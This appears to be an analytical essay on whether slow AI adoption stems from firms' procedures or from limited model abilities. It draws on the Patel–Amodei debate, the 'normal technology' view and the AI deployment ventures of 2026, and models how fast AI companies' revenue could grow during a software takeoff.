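Slow adoption shows some of both, depending on the kind of work. In programming, AI is already good enough to sell in large quantities, but big companies take months longer than start-ups to buy it. In most other office work, even organizations eager to use AI can't yet hand whole jobs to it. A takeoff would quickly fix the AI's weaknesses but might not shorten the delays inside firms much. So if weak AI explains most of today's slow adoption, revenue could rise abruptly once AI improves.

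### Patel's case that "diffusion is cope"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the question to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel called diffusion "cope", meaning that slow adoption is a comforting excuse when the real problem is that the AI can't do the job.

Patel argues that if AI were as capable as a person, it should be easier for firms to take on than a new employee. An AI system can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and its copies can share what they know. Hiring it is also less risky, because every copy of a tested model is the same, while a stranger may turn out to be a bad worker. Firms still take the trouble to hire people, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year.

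Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. His video editors become much more useful over their first six months as they learn his taste and what his audience likes. He has built AI tools for simpler tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates their work about seven out of ten, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee. Patel runs a small business and wants the tools to succeed, so slow procurement can't explain why he still hires people.

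His comparison with hiring leaves out the standard contracts, references, personnel departments and employment law that firms already rely on when they hire people. Few firms have anything similar for AI. A flaw in a model also affects every copy, whereas a bad hire does damage in one job. A firm might therefore be slower to take on an AI system than a person even if the two were equally good.

### Amodei's example of Claude Code

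Amodei points to Claude Code as evidence that AI's ability is not the only limit on adoption. Individual programmers and start-ups start using it many months before, for example, a large company that sells food, even though the tool is the same and any programmer can install it. The large company needs a legal review, security and compliance checks, and accounts for everyone. Its leaders have to understand the tool well enough to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 programmers will get it.

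This is good evidence that firms cause some of the delay, although Amodei has an interest in blaming his customers' procedures rather than his product. His account is compatible with the Census Bureau's finding that large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, because most small firms are shops, contractors and similar businesses, and very few are software start-ups. The ChatGPT Enterprise records also show that larger companies use the product less per employee, as his account would suggest.

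Amodei adds that large companies have adopted Claude Code much faster than Anthropic's ordinary API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some shortened their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code. The delay therefore depends partly on how much a firm expects to gain, and a better product can shorten it. But Amodei doesn't expect the delay to disappear, because he thinks even what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would not be an "infinitely compelling product".

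Patel and Amodei disagree less than Patel's slogan suggests. Patel accepts that diffusion would slow things slightly, and Amodei accepts that current AI falls short of human-level ability in general. Amodei also says that AI's unreliability at operating a computer partly limits its use.

Amodei and Patel disagree more about whether AI has to learn on the job. Amodei says few Claude Code users complain that it lacks experience at their company. It reads the existing code and learns at once what a new engineer might take six months to learn. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know, whereas a video editor has no such record of the boss's taste.

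Amodei thinks AI companies could earn trillions of dollars even if their models can't learn on the job. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He also sees a good chance that AI will be able to learn on the job within a year or two.

Patel's explanation fits the fact that so much AI revenue comes from programming. But programmers can also test AI's work easily, which would explain this even if on-the-job learning didn't matter.

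### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute much more of the delay to firms and institutions. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that its large economic effects will take decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, their adoption, and the wider changes in organizations and law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest.

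Product development can be slow because AI has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, taught itself chess in hours because its mistakes were harmless. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars drove in more places and collected better data, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round safe before expanding. Office mistakes usually do less harm than car crashes, but much of what an organization knows is unwritten. So for complex tasks, developers may have to repeat this learning inside each organization, and privacy rules can stop them from pooling the data.

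Firms then need time to reorganize, as factory owners did with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take a long time even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely discusses AI improving itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reply that a better-designed AI still couldn't remove external obstacles, such as regulation and institutions that resist change. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a workflow that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient.

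When some readers warmed to the essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor said this was the wrong reason, since they predict slow effects even if AI improves quickly. By the same logic, impressive new models don't count against their view, which can be tested only by how fast AI changes the economy. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, though in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This makes the exception harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show runaway self-improvement.

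Some of their obstacles are also gaps in AI's abilities. An AI system that could attend meetings, ask questions and remember the answers for months could pick up unwritten knowledge as a new employee does. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the essay claims, among other things, that current AI isn't yet ready to have a dramatic impact. Patel could therefore agree with the essay on why a firm can't hand over a job today, but disagree on how much a more capable AI would help. It would help a great deal with unwritten knowledge and reliability, but much less with liability or a slow purchasing department.

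Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. But they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, and are founding a research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward AI self-improvement. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

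### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that better AI could make most of the integration work unnecessary. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts a drop-in remote worker that would join a company like a new hire, message colleagues, use the existing software and do weeks' worth of work on a project alone.

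Aschenbrenner writes that weaker models need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change workflows and connect systems. Firms could take longer to do this work than AI companies take to build the drop-in worker. The drop-in worker would then arrive while firms were still integrating the weaker models, and the economic value of AI would jump. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm needs 30 months to fit current AI into its accounts department but would need only three months to onboard a drop-in AI worker. If the drop-in worker goes on sale in month 18, the firm can have it working by month 21, nine months before the original project would have ended. Using the first project to predict the second would overestimate the delay tenfold. Adoption lags measured on today's AI may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt a much more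 capable system.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a drop-in worker would be easy to integrate. It would still need access to confidential files, a budget and someone to answer for its mistakes. The firm would also have to test its reliability and decide what to do with existing staff. Taking on one AI worker might resemble hiring a person, but replacing a department would be closer to outsourcing it, and large companies can spend months negotiating an outsourcing contract.

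Aschenbrenner expected AI able to do essentially all remote work by about 2027. Epoch AI's tests and the Remote Labor Index show that no such AI existed by December 2026, but his deadline hasn't passed.

Outside programming, his account of weaker models has held up fairly well, since few firms have rebuilt their operations around AI. In programming, the weaker models have already produced a lot of revenue, which may be a small example of the jump he described. Coding agents need little integration, and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply once they became good enough to be widely useful. Adoption might be slower in jobs that involve more unwritten knowledge or whose results are harder to check.

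### What each explanation predicts

If firms are the bottleneck, use of existing models would keep rising even if AI companies released no better ones for a year, as legal departments finished their reviews and employees learned what the tools could do. If the models' ability is the bottleneck, use would soon level off and then jump when a better model came out.

A simple model makes the difference clearer:

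**work newly handed over each quarter = adjustment speed × (share of work AI could do − share already handed over)**

Suppose AI can do 10% of office work for a year, after which a better model raises this to 40%. Slow firms close 5% of the remaining gap each quarter and begin the year having handed over 4% of their work. Fast firms close 80% of the gap and have already handed over all 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

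| Share of work handed over | Slow firms | Fast firms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 4.0% | 10% |
| After a year with the same model | 5.1% | 10% |
| One quarter after the better model | 6.9% | 34% |
| One year after the better model | 11.6% | 40% |

In both cases, use accelerates after the better model is released. Even the slow firms' use grows faster in the first quarter after the release than in the whole year before it, because they can hand more work to the better model. A jump in spending after a release therefore doesn't prove that ability was the main limit. Better evidence is whether use grows while the model stays the same, and how long growth continues after a release.

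Outsiders rarely see either of these clearly. AI companies release new models every few months, so growth from the last model overlaps with growth from the next. They also change their prices and products between releases.

### Why the evidence is mixed

Revenue has sometimes jumped after the release of a better model, most clearly after Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI's revenue stayed flat after it introduced GPT-6.2. Better evidence that the models' ability matters is that adoption sped up among old and new ChatGPT Enterprise customers at the same time in early 2026.

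The number of firms using AI has grown far more slowly than AI revenue. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, says people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable." The surveys fit that description, but no ordinary technology company has grown its revenue this fast. Both patterns make sense if firms are slow to start using AI but existing users respond quickly to better models.

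People can also leave a better model unused for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. GPT-5 then made the switch to thinking automatic. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that daily use of thinking models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers.

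This shows that people won't necessarily use a model just because it is available, but the low use had several causes. Thinking took longer, free users could do only a little of it, and many people probably didn't know which model to pick from the menu. The example also shows that a product change can remove some delays almost immediately. Delays from a firm's legal review or reorganization are unlikely to disappear that quickly.

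Another way to separate the two explanations is to look at organizations with almost no adoption barriers, of which AI companies are the best example. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's report on the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers, whose daily use of coding agents was worth about $1,000 in early summer and had passed $7,000 by late August.

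Neither company had to persuade a customer or wait for a contract, yet their use of AI still grew enormously within months. The most likely reason is that the models improved, though employees were also learning to use them. The figures come from companies that profit from impressive results, and AI research suits coding agents unusually well. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the work at the company that makes Claude was not led by Claude, and slow customers can't explain that.

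Outside the AI companies, Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living, and they also couldn't hand over the tasks they tested to AI. Their experience and Patel's trouble finding an AI video editor suggest that AI's ability is still the main limit on replacing whole jobs.

Workplace rules can still block AI that would clearly help. In comments on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one reader who works close to the public sector describes an employer that blocks ordinary chatbots and offers a government-provided one that can't act as an agent. While working from home, the reader gave Claude some public data on a personal laptop and saved about half an hour. The employer's rules would have prevented this on a work computer. Another reader, who leads a software team, says its senior engineers no longer write code by hand, while a third, at a state agency, says nothing has changed in 18 months.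 These anecdotes are anonymous, but they show that workplaces can differ widely in how they adopt the same technology.

### Forecasts that separate ability from use

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to overcome its weaknesses sooner than he had before. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him, because he thinks AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results. For instance, researchers can measure exactly how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

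In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still attributes slow adoption to missing learning abilities, which make current models less productive, and says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". He expects automated AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce AI whose abilities are as general as people's. If he is right about why adoption is slow and what automated research will produce, the slow adoption of 2026 is a poor guide to adoption after that year of automated research. Kapoor and colleagues would expect much of the delay to remain.

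Few forecasts give separate dates for capable AI and its widespread use. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that date doesn't separate the time needed to improve AI from the time people need to adopt it.

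Alexander separates when AI will be good enough from how long adoption will take. His readers quote a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten that gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs will exist by 2027. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from when such AI exists to when AI actually does half of knowledge work, and gives a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Amodei's guess of one or two years, or at most five, before revenue reaches the trillions is much shorter, but it is a guess about revenue rather than how much knowledge work AI does.

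One reader multiplied Alexander's two 25% chances and got a 1-in-16 chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2030. This assumes the two events are independent. The chance would be higher if fast progress brought capable AI early and also made it easier to integrate. The figure also leaves out cases in which capable AI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and spreads even faster.

Even if the diffusion gap is long, AI revenue could still grow a lot before AI does half of knowledge work. If AI did 5% of the world's paid work and customers paid 20% of what that work now costs, AI companies would take in about $500 billion a year, two and a half times the current generative AI market.

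## Can AI companies, new firms or AI itself shorten the lag?

AI companies now send engineers into customers' firms to install AI, which can save a customer months. But OpenAI and Anthropic's ventures probably have fewer than a thousand of these engineers, and doing one project at every large US firm within six months would take about 150,000. AI could take over much of the engineers' work, but approvals, trials and retraining would still have to wait for people. During the pandemic, firms got through steps like these in days, but they had less choice then than they probably would in a takeoff.

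### The deployment ventures of May 2026

On May 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a company that would build Claude models into the operations of mid-sized businesses. Anthropic founded it with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, and the backers committed about $1.5 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI now agree on one thing* names regional healthcare networks and mid-sized manufacturers as typical customers. The company took the name Ode in July.

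A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls. The venture started with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, mostly investment and consulting firms.

Both ventures employ forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's firm to fit the vendor's product to its operations. The data-analysis company Palantir pioneered the role and had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016 (Orosz 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*).

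In a typical OpenAI project, the engineers first look for where AI could create the most value. They choose a few workflows with the customer's managers and staff, then build and test a system that connects the AI to the customer's data, tools and controls. A team has one to five engineers and stays for months to years, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. They work on site partly because firms rarely write down how they operate. Euclid Ventures' *Forward-Deployed Everything* (2026) gives the example of how a heating and air-conditioning company decides which customer inquiries to pursue.

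Private-equity firms are useful partners because they buy whole companies and usually control their boards. One owner can tell dozens of companies to start an AI project, so the AI company doesn't have to persuade each one. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Owners also expect to sell these companies later, and Lichtenberg reports that 85% of buyers now consider AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value a company. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, Anthropic's venture will also develop templates so engineers can repeat at one firm what worked at another.

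Some private-equity owners are putting their own AI specialists into the businesses they hold, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic is setting up a European consultancy with the private-equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin.

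An owner who orders a company to adopt AI can remove most of the delay from sales meetings and budget approval, but can do much less to speed up the work that follows. Companies with private-equity owners also employ fewer than a tenth of US workers.

### What the engineers have achieved

The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building an AI tool to analyze credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed its team a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others. 赵 reports that the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The engineer evidently knew something the bank's team would have taken much longer to discover. But at 80% accuracy, the tool still needs people to check its work. BBVA is also a founding partner of OpenAI's venture, so it is not a neutral source.

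Ode's best-documented project is for LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software. LogicGate paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an AI agent that helps set up new customers, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). The agent cut setup time from 120 days to 90 or less. LogicGate owns the agent and is selling it to other companies, so a single project could serve many firms.

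*The billable hour has a Claude Code problem* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a December podcast in which Ode's chief technology officer, Eddie Siegel, described some of the difficulties. Ode's engineers may build for months before anyone can measure a result. Some customers barely use what they get, and some teams realize halfway through a project that they have been measuring the wrong thing.

Siegel also described a client that paid about a dollar to process each document. Ode expected to cut this to about eight cents, and asked for a flat fee plus a share of any savings below twenty cents. The client refused because it believed Ode could cut the cost that far and wanted to keep the savings. Even if the whole eight cents went to an AI company, that would be only 8% of the original cost, compared with the 20% assumed in the earlier hypothetical. Faster adoption may therefore bring AI companies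 less revenue than the amount of work handed over would suggest.

### How many engineers would it take?

The work needed to install AI at many firms is easy to estimate roughly:

**engineer-months = engineers per project × months per project × number of projects**

Suppose a project takes three engineers six months, or 18 engineer-months. The team size and duration are guesses within the range OpenAI gives. The US has very roughly 50,000 firms with at least 250 employees.

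| Customers | Engineer-months | Engineers needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 businesses, one project each | 36,000 | 6,000 |
| 50,000 large US firms, one project each | 900,000 | 150,000 |
| 50,000 large US firms, ten projects each | 9 million | 1.5 million |

The figure in the last row is close to the country's total number of software developers, and ten projects would still leave most of a large firm's work unchanged.

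MarketScale reports that Ode had 100 engineers in July, and Parekh's *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (2026) reports about 160 in August. OpenAI's Deployment Company gained hundreds of engineers through its second acquisition, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI also has an internal team of about 200, which it keeps small on purpose, according to the newsletter Engineering Leadership.

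If the total is 1,000, which is probably generous, they could complete about 330 projects in six months and would need three years to get through the 2,000 businesses. If each project led to $5 million a year of extra AI use (an invented figure), six months of projects would add about $1.7 billion to AI companies' run-rate revenue, just over 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic already earn.

The estimate changes a lot with the assumptions, but not enough to make the plan work. Even if each project took two engineers three months, one project at each of the 50,000 firms would take 50,000 engineers. If the ventures doubled their staff every six months, they would need more than three and a half years to grow from 1,000 engineers to 150,000. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the ventures are still working out how to find enough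 engineers.

Other companies can install AI too. Accenture alone employs more than 700,000 people, and most large firms have their own programmers. Few of these people have built AI systems, though, and those who have are mostly busy. A joint press release (Goldman Sachs, 2026) calls the necessary expertise scarce "even among the world's most sophisticated organizations". Concentrating on the largest customers is more realistic. Ten projects at each Fortune 500 company would take 15,000 engineers six months, which the big consulting firms might manage if they made it their priority.

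### When AI does the installing

AI already does part of the engineers' work. Siegel says that Ode took over a job that another firm had staffed with more than 30 people, and that for a long time Ode used teams of two engineers and a part-time product manager. The comparison serves his interests, and the larger team may also have done other work.

Anthropic's customer interview *Q&A* gives a more detailed example from the payments company Ramp. One of its engineers asked Claude Fable to untangle parts of a large codebase that depended on each other in circles, and to make the program load parts only when needed. The model made a lot of progress on both, and Ramp merged much of the code. Ramp also ran a new version of another piece of software in the background for a few weeks to compare it with the old one. Anthropic chose to publish this account, and a technology company with its own programmers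 is an easy case. A wholesaler with a twenty-year-old ordering system may have nobody who can judge whether the new code is right.

Ode evidently still needs people who know how to do this. In August it bought Casper Studios, a consultancy that is good at connecting Claude to the software its customers already use (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*).

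Even if AI could do all the technical work, a project would still have to wait for people at several points. The table below gives invented times for a project whose steps happen one after another.

| Step | Weeks with human engineers | Weeks with AI doing the technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Read documents and map the data | 4 | 0.5 |
| Write connectors and move old code | 8 | 1 |
| Test on past cases | 2 | 0.5 |
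| Security and legal review | 4 | 4 |
| Negotiate the contract and budget | 4 | 4 |
| Run alongside the staff | 4 | 4 |
| Retrain staff and change jobs | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | **18** |

The technical work becomes seven times faster, but the project takes only 40% less time. The other steps still take 16 weeks, so faster AI alone could not bring the total below that.

AI would help much more with the shortage of engineers. Human installers have to serve customers in turn, so a firm at the back of the queue may wait for years. Copies of an AI system could work at all 50,000 firms at once, so each firm would wait mainly for its own lawyers, managers and staff. An 18-week project would then fit into a six-month takeoff, but only for firms that started almost immediately.

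Firms could also shorten the human steps. If the legal review, contract talks and retraining ran at the same time, the 18 weeks would fall to 10. Some of the trial could use old records, since AI can process a year of invoices in a day. But an accounts department may reasonably want to see the system handle at least one month-end before trusting it. The firm also has to decide whether to give an AI installer access to its confidential systems, which is a harder decision than letting a chatbot read one folder.

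AI installers would be especially useful for updates. The press release on Anthropic's venture says Claude's capabilities change monthly or even weekly, and that customers' systems have to change with them. Human teams couldn't update systems at thousands of firms that often.

### Firms that start with AI

A new firm can avoid most of this because it has no old software, jobs or approval rules to replace. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue with about 300 employees. That is more than $3 million per employee, compared with roughly $90,000 at Accenture. But Anysphere is exceptionally successful, and it pays much of its revenue to the companies whose models it uses.

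Some new firms sell finished work. Lichtenberg writes that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. He cites Julien Bek, a partner at Sequoia, an investment firm that backs Ode. Bek argued that the next great company would sell outcomes such as legal services or insurance processing. If a company already pays an outside supplier to process its documents, it can switch to an AI-based supplier without redesigning its departments. The company can judge the finished documents and let the supplier decide how to check the AI. This works best for tasks that firms already outsource or could easily separate from the rest of their work.

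New firms usually take market share slowly, however good their product is. Tesla grew to $100 billion in yearly sales at a record pace, but by then it sold only about 2% of the world's new cars. Online shopping made up less than 1% of US retail sales in 2000 and about 16% in 2025. An AI-based services firm could grow faster because it doesn't need factories or warehouses, but it would still have to win customers who have contracts with other suppliers.

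A small market share can nevertheless bring in a lot of AI revenue. Suppose AI-first firms have 1% of a market and spend 30% of their revenue on AI, while established firms spend 0.1%. The newcomers then spend three times as much on AI as all their established competitors together. If they double their share to 2% in six months, AI spending in that market rises by about three-quarters, even though 98% of the market has hardly changed. (The numbers are invented.)

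Another way to get customers quickly is to buy an established firm. OpenAI has taken a stake (WinBuzzer, 2026) in Thrive Holdings, which buys businesses such as accounting and IT services firms to rebuild them around AI. The buyer gets clients and licensed staff on the first day, but also the old software and habits that a new firm would avoid.

### How firms switched to remote work

The best evidence that firms can change within weeks comes from the pandemic. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays in 2019 and about 60% in the spring of 2020. In a McKinsey survey that year, executives said their companies had taken about 11 days to introduce or expand remote work, and estimated that it would have taken more than a year before the pandemic. Their estimates of the normal delay came from memory,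 but the difference would still be very large if they were far off.

Engineers could hardly have done a year's technical work in 11 days, so much of that normal delay must have been meetings, approvals and reluctance. The human steps in an AI project could presumably shrink too.

But remote work was a much easier change. Most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection, and video-call software was ready to use. The same people did the same jobs from a different place, so firms didn't have to find out whether a new kind of worker was reliable or decide who would be responsible for its mistakes.

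The switch also seems to have made firms readier for AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used US job advertisements to test whether companies that hired more remote workers in 2021–2022 later looked for more people to work with generative AI. Technologically advanced companies may do more of both, so Schubert compared companies that faced different levels of competition for workers from employers likely to offer remote jobs. This competition pushed some companies into remote work more than others for reasons that had little to do with their own interest in AI.

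In 2023–2024, the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI was 0.4 percentage points higher at companies whose remote share was 10 points higher. For the same gap between occupations within a company, the difference was 0.7 points. Companies that went remote hired more people with technical and managerial skills, and in discussions with investors they linked remote work to spending on data, cloud services and security that AI also needs. The effect was considerably larger at companies that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that remote work had suited these companies badly and that they used automation to compensate.

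Job advertisements are better evidence of a company's plans than of its AI use. The method also fails if places with strong competition for remote workers adopted AI early for other reasons. Schubert controls for industry and companies' earlier technical skills, which makes this less likely. If the result is right, firms did some of the preparation for AI years before they needed it, and those that prepared most could adopt it first in a takeoff.

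### Would competition press as hard?

In March 2020, an office firm that refused to go remote often had to stop working. Competition would rarely force firms to change that abruptly. As an invented example, suppose a firm's rival takes 18 weeks to hand its work to AI, then cuts its prices and attracts 5% of the firm's remaining customers each month. By the end of a six-month takeoff, the firm would have lost about a tenth of its customers. This would worry its managers, but they would have little time to respond before the takeoff ended.

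The pressure could come sooner if managers acted on what they expected. A private-equity firm that expected slow adopters to become worthless soon could order all its companies to start adopting AI immediately. Customers can also leave much faster in some markets, such as online services without long contracts, where a firm might have only weeks to match a cheaper rival.

A takeoff would also give firms a reason to wait that they didn't have in the pandemic. AI would be better a month later, while video calls would have been much the same. Managers would have to weigh that improvement against the customers they might lose by waiting, and those with loyal customers or long contracts could reasonably wait.

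## Could revenue grow within the months of a software takeoff?

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps double or triple in a six-month takeoff if firms adopted AI about as fast as the two companies' sales grew in 2026. It probably couldn't grow tenfold, even if AI's abilities did. But an AI company could get through such a takeoff on the money and chips it already had, so limited revenue growth would do little to slow it.

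### How fast an S-curve can rise

Suppose a, the share of work that firms hand over to AI, follows a logistic curve (the standard S-curve). The odds, a/(1 − a), are the ratio of work handed over to work still left to people, and they grow by the same percentage every month.

Let T be the number of years the share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 9 in that time, so they multiply by 81. Over τ years they multiply by 81^(τ/T), and the share goes from a₁ to a₂:

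**a₂/(1 − a₂) = 81^(τ/T) × a₁/(1 − a₁)**

Rearranging gives the growth of the share itself:

**a₂/a₁ = 81^(τ/T) × (1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁)**

The last fraction is below 1 because people have less work left at the end than at the start, so the share can multiply by at most 81^(τ/T). If AI starts with 2% of the work and T is one year, its share can grow at most ninefold in six months and actually grows 7.8-fold, to 15.5%. The limit is close to the actual growth early in the curve and far above it later.

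If prices and the total amount of work stay the same, revenue obeys the same limit. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate of about $130 billion at the end of October 2026, which gives these limits for a six-month takeoff:

| T | Most that revenue can multiply | Highest run-rate after six months | Most extra revenue received in the six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.25× | $162 billion | $8 billion |
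| 5 years | 1.55× | $202 billion | $17 billion |
| 2 years | 3× | $390 billion | $53 billion |
| 1 year | 9× | $1.2 trillion | $172 billion |

The last column shows what the companies would receive on top of the $65 billion they would take in without growth. It is small compared with the rise in the run-rate, because most of the growth comes near the end. With a T of two years, the run-rate triples but the companies have only $53 billion more to spend.

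The share is measured against all the paid work that AI might eventually do, so a better model doesn't restart the curve. It can make the curve steeper, though, which means a shorter T. The limit also holds for a company with several products on separate S-curves, as long as each already has some sales and none has a shorter T. A product launched during the takeoff can push growth past the limit, because any sales are an infinite percentage increase from zero.

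### What T has been so far

The formula also works backwards. If revenue multiplied by some factor over τ years, then:

**T = τ × ln 81 / ln(growth factor)**

Since ln 81 is about 4.39, T is a little over six times the doubling time. The table applies this to the history described above. The first three rows use growth in the odds as the growth factor. The revenue rows use growth in revenue, because nobody knows how large the market will eventually be.

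| What grew | Change | Implied T |
|---|---|---|
| Dial service in AT&T's system, 1930–1940 | 32% to 60% | 38 years |
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899–1929 | 5% to 78% | 31 years |
| US businesses using AI, past year | 18% to 25% | 11 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's run-rate, since August 2026 | Doubling every 6–9 months | 3–5 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's run-rate, January to mid-August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 2.2 years |
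| Anthropic's run-rate, January to mid-May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | 1.0 year |

Anthropic's latest figures fall between these extremes. Its run-rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That growth implies a T of 2.8 years, though a single month is weak evidence. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the run-rate combines usage charges from a rolling 28-day window with a month of subscriptions, and nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data.

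### Why revenue makes adoption look faster than it is

Taken literally, Anthropic's growth in early 2026 would mean that firms could raise the share of their work they hand to AI from 10% to 90% in about a year, but no other evidence here suggests they can. Over the past year, the share of US businesses using AI at all rose at a pace that would take a decade to go from 10% to 90%.

Much of the difference comes from heavier use and better models, which led firms that had already adopted AI to spend more. Their spending might have grown little if the models had not improved.

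The market was also narrow. A T of one or two years may be about right for programmers, but accounts departments may not move that fast. Anthropic's figure is further inflated because the company was taking customers from OpenAI, and because the period is the fastest four and a half months in its recent history.

So T is about ten years for firms starting to use AI, and two to five years for their spending on it. The shorter estimate is more relevant to revenue in a takeoff, because heavier use brings in money just as new adoption does. A takeoff might shorten that time by making AI much easier to install, or might lengthen it if programmers' spending levelled off before other departments were ready.

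### Faster routes to revenue

An AI company has several ways to raise revenue without waiting for firms to reorganize. The quickest is to sell more to existing customers, most of whom pay by usage. EconoTimes reports that more than 11,900 customers brought Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the twelve months to September 2026, including more than 1,900 that brought in at least $1 million and about 250 that brought in at least $10 million. If every customer in the two lower groups rose to the minimum for the next group, Anthropic would gain at most $24 billion a year, which is large compared with the $35 billion it booked over those twelve months.

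Higher prices could raise revenue even faster. A company that collected 40% of the value of its work instead of 20% would double its revenue immediately if its customers stayed, which would depend on its rivals. In his interview with Patel, Amodei predicts that AI will remain an industry of three or four large companies, like cloud computing, because entering it costs so much. He expects prices to stay above cost there, especially since the models have different strengths. A takeoff would strengthen the leader's position if it created a lead that rivals couldn't close for months. But a company that held back its newest model would have to sell an older one that rivals could already match.

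Consumers can buy AI without a legal review or a purchasing department. In a hypothetical case where 100 million people each paid an extra $50 a month for a much better assistant, AI companies would earn another $60 billion a year. Amodei considers consumer revenue less stable than business revenue, but that instability matters less to a company that needs the money for only a few months.

A government could spend more than any other single customer. A contract worth $100 billion a year would equal roughly a tenth of the US military budget and raise the two companies' combined revenue by more than three-quarters. Governments usually buy slowly, but they can move quickly when they believe national security is at stake. They can also take what they want without paying the market price. In one scenario by AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a government requisitions the country's main computing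 centers.

The AI company could also use its systems to trade or make its own products instead of selling AI to customers. Patel suggests to Amodei that if JPMorgan or Moderna doesn't want to employ a data center full of geniuses, the geniuses can start their own company. An AI company could write and sell new software within weeks. Trading would be quick too, but the available profits are limited. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, took in about $20 billion in 2024, so an AI company that matched its entire business would add about 15% to the industry leaders' revenue. Drugs would eventually earn far more, but they need clinical trials. Amodei expects AI to make trials much faster, "but not infinitely fast".

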